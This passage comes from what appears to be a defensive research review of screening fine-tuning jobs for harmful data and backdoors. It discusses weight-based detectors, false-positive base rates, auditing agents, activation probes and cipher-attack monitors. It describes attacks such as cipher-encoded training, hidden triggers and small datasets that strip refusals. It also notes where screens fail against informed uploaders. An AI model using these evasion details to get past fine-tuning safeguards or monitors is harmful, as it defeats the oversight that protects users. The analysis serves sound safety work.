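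The work by Cao and colleagues suggests a preliminary test that takes less computation. The host can run a harmful request through the model and read its internal activity just before it would begin to answer, without generating the answer. Among fine-tunes of the same base model, this reading correlated fairly well with how much refusals had weakened, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. The scale differed between base models, so each would need its own threshold. Neither this reading nor an ordinary test would rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

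If the data looks innocent but the model is less safe, the host can try to repair the model. Retraining with another seed would not be enough for the writing assistant, since even the best of the three Alpaca runs complied with 34.4% of harmful requests. A host with access to the data could remove high-risk examples, retrain, and then check that the model still does what the customer wanted.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) proposes patching uploaded models without further training. The method extracts a safety direction from the original chat model's internal activity and turns it into a small adapter that a host can attach to any fine-tune of that model. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original chat model, and the patch raised their scores by about 8.5 points. Much of the 4.9-point gap comes from one of the eight,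 the version from before chat training. Without it, the average gap was about 3.1 points.

The patch has side effects. On a second family of models, based on Qwen3-1.7B, average safety had not fallen, and the main problem was that the fine-tunes refused too many harmless requests. The patch still raised safety above the original level, but the trade-off with needless refusals and general ability was sharper. A host should therefore confirm that safety has fallen before applying a patch, instead of patching every flagged model.

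A provider can also alter the base model before customers fine-tune it. Orgad and colleagues set to zero about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 weights, chosen because they supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. After the same training on Dolly, the altered Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.036, compared with 0.300 for the unaltered model. The reduction was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, from 0.224 to 0.153. The altered models also refused more harmless requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, so the method is much better at keeping honest customers from accidentally weakening the safeguards than at stopping an attacker.

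Questioning the customer makes sense when there is evidence about intent, such as openly harmful training examples or a hidden trigger. Weakened refusals alone are poor grounds for suspicion, because ordinary instruction data often causes them. With an uploaded adapter, the host could ask what the customer trained it for and request a sample of the data. It could also offer to restore the refusals. The company with the writing assistant would probably accept, while someone who wanted a model without safeguards would have a reason to object. An honest customer might also object if this made the assistant refuse ordinary work.

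## How many innocent customers would be flagged?

If harmful jobs are rare, most customers a screen flags will be innocent, even if its false positive rate is low. That rate applies to every benign job, and there may be hundreds or thousands of benign jobs for each harmful one.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a host receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, 100 of which use harmful data. Its screen catches 50% of the harmful jobs and has a false positive rate of 1%.

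- **Harmful jobs flagged:** 50% of 100, or 50.
- **Innocent jobs flagged:** 1% of 99,900, or 999.
- **Share of flags that are right:** 50 out of 1,049, or about 1 in 21.

A flagged job is still more likely to be harmful than a job picked at random, which has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. But a host that refused every flagged job would turn away 20 innocent ones for each harmful one it stopped, and the other 50 harmful jobs would get through. For half of the flagged jobs to be harmful, a screen that catches 50 harmful jobs could flag only 50 innocent ones, a false positive rate of 0.05%.

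The number of customers affected depends on how many jobs each one submits. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's service, according to the company's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*. An innocent customer with 50 jobs, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, would have a 39% chance of at least one. But one customer's jobs tend to resemble each other, so false flags would probably fall repeatedly on a smaller group of customers.

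### Turning an AUROC into flags

Studies often report an AUROC without the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Getting from one to the other requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. The simplest is that benign and harmful scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. If the benign scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful scores have an average of d, then

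AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone.

The update norm had an AUROC of 0.71 in the main comparison by Bao and colleagues. The calculation for a false positive rate of 1% is:

1. Φ(0.553) = 0.71, so d = 0.553 × √2 = 0.783.
2. The threshold is 2.326, because 1% of benign scores are higher than that.
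3. The threshold is 2.326 − 0.783 = 1.543 standard deviations above the harmful average, and about 6% of harmful scores are higher than that.

The norm would therefore catch 6 of the 100 harmful jobs and flag the same 999 innocent ones, so about 1 in 165 flagged jobs would be harmful. To catch half of the harmful jobs, the host would have to lower the threshold to 0.783, which would flag about 21,700 innocent jobs.

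The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are. Both screens in this table have a false positive rate of 1%.

| Harmful jobs per 100,000 | Innocent jobs flagged | Harmful jobs flagged by the 50% screen | Share of its flags that are right | Harmful jobs flagged by the norm | Share of its flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.06% |
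| 100 | 999 | 50 | 4.8% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 500 | 34% | 61 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 85% | 613 | 41% |

The bell-curve assumption can be badly wrong at the high scores that matter here. Two versions of the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested had the same AUROC of 0.811. The formula predicts that a detector with this AUROC would catch 14% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, but one version caught 4.2% and the other 56.2%.

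The 6% estimate for the norm may be too low. Jobs with mostly harmful data had much larger norms than the rest, so the harmful scores probably don't form a single bell curve. Applying the formula separately to each of the eight harmful shares that Bao and colleagues tested, from 1% to 100%, gives an average of about 20%. Even at 20%, only about 1 flag in 50 would be correct if 100 of the 100,000 jobs were harmful.

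Even a much more accurate screen would flag mostly innocent jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. TRACE had an AUROC of 0.995 for jobs with 5% harmful data. By the same formula, it would catch 91 of 100 such jobs but also flag 999 innocent ones, so only 1 flag in 12 would be correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would catch 71 harmful jobs and flag 100 innocent ones, so about 42% of flags would be correct. The norm would gain little from the same change, since it would catch only one harmful job while flagging 100 innocent ones.

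### How common are harmful jobs?

No provider appears to have published what share of its fine-tuning jobs are abusive, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is closest to reality.

Providers publish some enforcement figures. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. These figures count accounts of all kinds, not fine-tuning jobs, and accounts can be banned for reasons such as using the service from an unsupported region. Calculating the share of accounts banned would also require the total number of accounts.

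*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* gives the closest figure for adapters, from a survey of public image adapters. Of the 13,224 with detailed training records, 22 (about 1 in 600) combined a rare trigger word with regularisation, which means adding ordinary images so that the model behaves normally without the trigger. This combination can hide a backdoor, but people also use it to teach a model what a particular person or object looks like, and an attacker can leave the details out of the record. The frequency of this training recipe is therefore not a measure of how common abuse is.

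### Setting a threshold

A host needs only the scores of benign jobs to set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate. With 1,000 benign jobs and a target of 1%, it puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that ten jobs are above it.

With a target false positive rate of 0.1%, only one of the 1,000 benign jobs scores above the threshold, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two most unusual jobs. If the host sets the threshold at the highest of n benign scores, and new customers resemble those in the set, the next benign job has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher. About 1,000 jobs therefore give a false positive rate of 0.1% on average. But the true rate still has a 14% chance of exceeding 0.2%, because the set may contain no unusual jobs. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, the host needs 2,995 benign jobs.

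Published screens use far fewer benign adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used about 80 to set each threshold. If a threshold were set at the highest of 80 benign scores, we could be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below about 3.7%. They set theirs somewhat above the highest benign score, which should lower the rate, but 80 adapters are too few to estimate by how much.

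Bulut shows that a threshold set on one group of models can be much too low or too high for another. Four simple scripts read the same summaries of weight changes as the language model, and each used the lowest threshold that flagged no clean model in a development set. On 320 new clean models, one script flagged 26, or 8.1%. Another flagged none of the 320 but caught only 15 of 47 backdoored models. A lower threshold would have caught 40 while flagging no more clean models than the language model did. A third script flagged none of the clean or backdoored models.

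When the mix of customers changes, the extra false flags can fall mainly on one group. Suppose a host has set its threshold correctly for a false positive rate of 1%, and then 10% of its innocent jobs start coming from a new kind of customer whose scores average one standard deviation higher. About 9.2% of the new customers' jobs would exceed the threshold. The number of innocent jobs flagged would rise from 999 to about 1,820, about half of them from the new customers. The overall false positive rate would be 1.8%, which would not show the much higher rate for this group.

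The host could set a separate threshold for each base model, training method or type of customer, but each threshold would need its own set of benign jobs. Ten groups at a false positive rate of 0.1% would need about 30,000 benign jobs in total. Alternatively, the host could flag a fixed number of the highest-scoring jobs each week. This would keep the reviewers' workload steady, but the host would not know how many flagged jobs were innocent until someone reviewed them.

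### What a test with no false flags proves

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that a screen flags none of n independent benign jobs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in 20 would produce no false flags. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n.

The limit is high for several published results that look perfect. The last column applies each result's limit to the 99,900 innocent jobs in the worked example.

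| Result | Benign cases, none flagged | 95% upper limit | Innocent jobs flagged at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, healthy and drifted adapters | At most 5 | 45% or more | 45,000 or more |
| Bao and colleagues, TRACE at a 10% harmful share, each model | 10 | 26% | 25,900 |
| Bulut, LoRA adapters | 48 | 6.0% | 6,000 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each model | 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, adapters unrelated to age | 627 | 0.48% | 480 |

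These are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. Bao and colleagues report an AUROC for TRACE but do not set a threshold, so the calculation assumes that the host sets it at or above the highest benign score.

Paul reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the AUROC, but this understates the uncertainty. The interval comes from bootstrapping, a common method that repeatedly draws new samples from the test results. If the results contain no errors, neither do the samples, so the interval has no width however small the test. Paul points this out and says the real uncertainty comes from having only two to five test adapters of each kind.

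The formula also assumes that the benign cases are independent. The 48 clean adapters in Bulut's test came from only eight random seeds, and adapters with the same seed shared training tasks, so they provide less evidence than 48 unrelated jobs would. Bulut calculated upper limits only for models that each had their own seed and data. The language model flagged 7 of 320 such models, or 2.2%, with an upper limit of 4.07%. In the worked example, about 2,190 innocent jobs would be flagged, or up to 4,070 at the upper limit.

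Egler and colleagues audited each of five benign models 20 times, for a total of 100 audits. Repeating an audit shows how consistent the agent is, but the sample still contains only five models. Even if the agent had flagged none of them, the upper limit on the chance of flagging a new innocent customer's job would be 45%.

A large sample does not help if it leaves out the difficult cases. The 627 image adapters all had subjects unrelated to age, so the 0.48% limit does not cover adapters whose subjects are young-looking adults. The 50 benign adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested came from four datasets that were also used to fit the screen, so their 5.8% limit applies only to jobs with similar data.

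The absence of false flags has to be considered together with the true positive rate. Bulut's reviewer flagged none of the 48 clean adapters and none of the 48 backdoored ones.

### What the mistakes cost

In the worked example, with 20 false flags for each harmful job, refusing every flagged job makes sense only if letting a harmful job through is more than 20 times as bad as refusing an innocent one. For the norm screen, it would have to be more than about 160 times as bad.

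Reviewing flagged jobs instead of refusing them burdens customers less, but it takes staff time. If each review took half an hour, the 1,049 flags from the first screen would take about 525 hours, or 10.5 hours for each harmful job found. The norm screen's flags would take slightly less time in total but about 82 hours for each harmful job found. These figures assume reviewers always reach the right answer, which would be hard for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

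Customers' complaints about existing checks on training data give some idea of how false flags affect them. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that Microsoft's service had rejected for violent content, although the customer needed those examples to build a classifier and already had permission to change the content filters on deployed models. *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes cutting a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before the service accepted it.

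Other customers found the decisions inconsistent. According to *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, OpenAI's service rejected nearly all of one customer's jobs, although it had accepted the same data before. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that a dataset worked with GPT-3.5 but not newer models. These are the customers' own accounts, and they don't show how often such rejections happen or whether the data was harmless.

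A false flag from a parameter-change screen could be harder to resolve. Ayala's error message included the type of content and the number of examples affected, so the customer had something to remove or dispute. A high norm or TRACE score does not identify any training example. The host also needs the changed weights to calculate the score, so the customer would find out only after spending time and perhaps money on training.

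Resubmitting the job might not help either. Bulut had 31 of the summaries reviewed a second time, and every verdict stayed the same. The language model wrongly flagged seven clean models, and it flagged five of them again when given different instructions about what the fine-tuning was allowed to change. A wrongly flagged customer would need a different kind of check, or a person who could overrule the screen.

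Appeals can correct some mistaken bans but are a poor way to count them. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*. The overturned bans were 3.3% of appeals and 0.1% of the 1.45 million bans. Some innocent people probably never appealed, and neither percentage is a false positive rate, which is the share of all innocent accounts that are banned.

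The damage from missing a harmful job varies even more. An adapter that produces images of child abuse can cause serious harm each time someone uses it, so a host might accept many false flags to find one. A model that has become more willing to answer harmful requests adds less danger if similar models are already free to download. A host that screens for both should therefore set separate thresholds, and it could refuse jobs automatically only where the flags are reliable enough.

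## What does the screen add to other checks?

A weight screen adds most when a host does not have the training data and cannot lawfully test the model's outputs. If the host can run the model, a short test of its outputs may find at least as many harmful jobs.

| Check | What the host needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The training examples | Running a classifier on every example | Harm that no single example shows, such as encoded text |
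| Testing the model's answers | The finished model, and permission to generate answers | Generating and judging hundreds of answers | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger or cipher |
| Reading internal activity | Both models and some test prompts | A few dozen runs of the models, plus preparation for each base model | Changes that the test prompts do not activate |
| Monitoring use | Access to customers' requests | A calculation on every request | Requests unlike those used to fit the monitor |
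| Screening the weights | The base and adapted weights, and usually a reference set | Arithmetic on the weights, plus training the references for each base model | Kinds of job that the references lack |

### What data filters and standard tests miss

Filtering the training data is the only one of these checks that can stop a job before training starts. Microsoft runs its filter while importing the data and does not charge the customer if the job fails because of harmful content.

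The filter can miss attacks whose examples each look harmless. Egler and colleagues ran their eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. The two datasets with the most flagged examples both drew on HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers in which the tool flags 10.75% of examples. In one of the two, the tool flagged none of the attacker's own examples, which made up 1% of the data. A host that rejected this dataset because of its flagged examples would have stopped the attack by luck, and would also have rejected honest customers who used HelpSteer.

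Standard tests of the finished model use ordinary prompts, and many of the attacked models seemed fairly safe when Egler and colleagues asked them harmful questions in plain text. A tester needs the cipher or trigger to ask questions as the attacker would, and the best place to find it is the training data.

### An agent that audits the whole job

The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built combines these sources. It runs on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, scores each job from 0 to 10 and has six tools, which it can use in any order:

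- read single training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model
- send the same prompt to the base model and the fine-tuned one
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- run that test in an adapted form, for example with every request in a cipher
- write and run Python code

In one audit, the agent read three examples from a cipher dataset, worked out the cipher and used it to ask the base and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The base model's reply was confused, but the fine-tuned model answered in cipher, and the agent decoded the instructions.

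The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits on eight attacks and five benign jobs. They audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 attack audits and 100 benign audits per set. The table shows the percentage of attack audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Standard test | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
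| Training examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training examples and prompts | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Training examples, prompts and adapted test | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same, plus the summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| The same, plus the summary and Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, the best result at that rate, but it makes almost no difference at a 5% rate. The 56.2% figure is fragile because, with 100 benign audits, a 1% rate allows only one false flag. One or two unusually high benign scores can therefore move the threshold and change the result greatly.

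With all its tools, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time. It did worst on the number sequences generated by a misaligned model, which give almost no hint of the attack. Some of its false positives were partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model, so better tools can produce more false positives.

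An audit that used only the training examples and prompts cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Detection at a 0% false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 49.4% when another agent read the reports of ten such audits and investigated further. This costs at least ten times as much as a single audit, but still only around a tenth as much as the average job. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4 might do better.

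### Reading the model's internal activity

An auditor who does not know the trigger or cipher can look for changes inside the model instead. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, does this with 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the customer's field:

1. The host runs each prompt through the base model and the fine-tuned model without generating an answer.
2. It takes the internal activity of a middle layer at the last token and subtracts the base model's activity from the fine-tuned model's.
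3. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features out of many. The host trains this network once for each base model.
4. It removes features that mostly reflect writing style and formatting.
5. It squares what remains and adds it up to get the score, then compares the scores with those from a benign fine-tune.

The method needs no examples of harmful training. Parekh tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by mixing harmful medical advice into benign medical data. The AUROC was 1.000 at every share of harmful data from 1% to 20%. A comparison method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs detected no harmful data at shares below 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score was not responding to just any change.

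Results were weaker on SmolLM2-1.7B, where the AUROC was about 0.82 and the scores of benign fine-tunes varied much more, and for rank-4 LoRA adapters, where the AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86. In tests by Bao and colleagues, which used larger models and rank-8 adapters, CANARY did only about as well as the update norm.

The two studies may also have measured different things. Parekh seems to compare the scores of individual prompts in a contaminated model with those in a clean one, whereas Bao and colleagues compare whole fine-tuning jobs. A perfect separation between two models' prompt scores does not show that a host could tell hundreds of harmful jobs from thousands of varied benign ones.

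A host could also use CANARY's scores to decide which prompts to try first in later testing. When Parekh ranked prompts by score, those at the top produced harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for those in the middle.

### Monitoring requests after deployment

Checks before deployment depend on predicting what an attacker will ask, while a monitor runs on the actual request. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark of benign and cipher-based fine-tunes, and uses it to compare several monitors on Llama 3.1 70B.

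The best of these checks was a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's activity at the last token of a request to estimate whether the request is harmful. The researchers fitted one probe to activity from eight fine-tunes, four benign and four with ciphers. Its accuracy on harmful requests averaged over 99% across seven ciphers. Accuracy was lowest, at 96.8%, on a cipher absent from the probe's training data, and was 99.5% on a cipher from a new family.

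The alternatives were less consistent across ciphers. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost no encoded requests. A separate Claude model, told to watch for ciphers, caught nearly everything in five of the seven ciphers, but only 80.7% and 45.8% in the two that hide words in lines of poetry. The fine-tuned model, asked to judge its own inputs, caught 88.5% and 87.4% in those two, but a host should not rely on its judgement because the customer's data may have changed it.

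The probe also needs the least extra compute of these monitors, because it reads activity the model already computes when it answers. But it must be fitted to suitable examples. A probe fitted only to plain text did poorly on ciphers, and adding one family of ciphers to the examples improved it greatly. The researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

When a monitor raises a false alarm, an honest customer can lose one answer instead of a whole fine-tuning job. But the host has to keep monitoring for as long as the model is in use, and it cannot monitor a model that the customer downloads and runs elsewhere.

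### When the weights are the main evidence

The host of an uploaded adapter usually doesn't have its training data. The host can still prompt the model, but the auditing agent did badly without the data. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught 1.4% of attacks by sending prompts and 19.4% with the standard test. The weights are the only other evidence the host has before customers start using the model.

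When generating the content would be illegal, the host can score only the weights or, as in Gaussian probing, the model's internal activity. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* points out that this also means nobody has to look at abusive images. Matching images against a database of known abuse material would not help detect newly generated ones.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) similarly argues for scoring a language model's activity because the auditor never has to produce or store harmful answers. It treats a clean result as one piece of evidence for a human auditor, not as proof that the model is safe.

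Private customer data is a less clear case. A provider may have promised not to inspect the training examples it holds, and a weight screen does not have to read them. But weights also reveal something about the data; the singular-vector fingerprint, for example, can identify the subject of an adapter's training images. A customer who wants to keep that subject private might reasonably object to the screen too.

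### Why it matters who runs the training

A provider that trains on the customer's data knows the training setup, so it can build matched controls. It also knows that the weight update came from training on that data, and it can rerun a flagged job with another random seed to see whether the score changes.

The provider can screen a job before training ends. OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. In Parekh's test with 5% harmful data, the CANARY score crossed its alarm threshold at the first saved copy. A provider could stop such a job early, or at least start an audit.

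OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. When they do, the latest weight update covers only part of the change from the original release. The provider should measure the distance from both the original release and the previous version, because the two cipher attacks that Egler and colleagues tested used two rounds of training.

An uploader controls both the file that the host measures and the description of how the model was trained. Published screens are not secure against an uploader who knows how they work. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model is harmless if it was uploaded than if the provider trained it.

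### Proving that an update stays within a bound

Cryptography can establish some facts about an update even if the uploader isn't trusted. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The fine-tuner first publishes a short code, called a commitment, that commits them to specific weights without disclosing those weights. They then prove that the difference from the base model stays within a limit on its norm, its rank or the number of changed weights.

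The norm proof relies on random projections. Each projection gives every entry of the update a random plus or minus sign and adds the results. For the update (3, 4), which has norm 5, the four possible sums are 7, −1, 1 and −7. Their squares average 25, the norm squared. Large updates therefore tend to produce large sums, and the verifier accepts the update only if every sum is below a threshold.

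The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, using a rank-8 adapter, then tested the system on it. The 1.7-megabyte proof took about six minutes to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check. But the prototype simulated part of the cryptography, so these figures could be different for a secure version.

In separate tests, the verifier rejected all 500 updates that broke the rank limit and all 500 that changed too many weights. It also rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit, but this result does not fit the published formula. With the stated settings of 40 projections and an error level of 0.005, the formula puts the threshold at 4.4 times the norm limit. Projections of an update at 1.5 times the limit would rarely exceed that threshold, so the verifier would reject only about 13% of such updates. Either the tests used a stricter threshold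 or the formula is wrong.

A host that already has the weights does not need such a proof, since it can calculate the update's norm and rank directly. The proofs are more useful to a regulator or business customer who has to check a model without seeing its weights. Shang and colleagues state that a limit on the update does not guarantee benign behaviour. A rank-8 adapter can remove refusals, and Lu and colleagues found that harmful behaviour can return with weights very close to the base model's.

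### Screening first and auditing second

A host could use a weight screen that takes little compute to decide which jobs get a resource-intensive audit. The host could then set a lower threshold for flagging jobs than it would for refusing them, because a job flagged by mistake would only be audited.

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful. Suppose the screen sends 80% of harmful jobs and 5% of innocent ones to an audit, which then flags 56.2% of harmful jobs and 1% of innocent ones.

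| Design | Audits | Harmful jobs found | Innocent jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every job | 100,000 | 56 | 999 |
| Screen first, with independent errors | 5,075 | 45 | 50 |
| Screen first, with both checks wrong about the same innocent jobs | 5,075 | 45 | 999 |

If the two checks make independent errors, the host misses 11 harmful jobs it would otherwise have found but flags 95% fewer innocent customers. If both checks are wrong about the same innocent jobs, the host saves money on audits but spares no innocent customers from being flagged. The errors could well overlap on ordinary data that weakens refusals, because the audit can find a real loss of safety and the update may resemble one from harmful training.

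The screen also limits what the audit can find. If the screen used the update norm, only about 19 of the 100 harmful jobs would reach the audit, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, and the audit would find about 11 of them.

Evidence is limited on whether different checks make different mistakes. For image adapters, combining the singular-vector fingerprint with Gaussian probing improved results, which suggests that their errors did not fully overlap. For example, the fingerprint was better at recognising objects and land cover, while Gaussian probing was better at birds, scenes and textures.

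Bulut's results for language models are less encouraging. The output comparison that caught most of the backdoored LoRA adapters also caught 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, while the weight summaries caught 40. The weight summaries could therefore have caught at most one full fine-tune that the output comparison missed, and they caught no additional adapters. They also saved little computation, because the output comparison took only twelve runs of the models. However, the sample tasks happened to contain the part of the web address that the backdoor changed, and a host would not always have such tasks.

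No study covered here ran a weight screen and then a full audit on the same language-model fine-tuning jobs. Egler and colleagues expect that access to the model's internals would help their agent, but they did not test this.

The value of a layered design also depends on whether the provider does the training or receives an upload. When the provider does the training, a $1 audit is cheap next to a $120 job, so the provider may as well audit every job. The audit is relatively more expensive for very small jobs, and it costs more than the ten-example attack, which cost under $0.20. There may be too many uploads to audit them all, which makes a first screen more useful, but the audit is also weaker for uploads because it lacks the training data.

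The host should also audit a random sample of unflagged jobs, whichever screen it uses. If it audits only flagged jobs, it will learn how often the screen wrongly flags innocent customers but not how many harmful jobs the screen misses.
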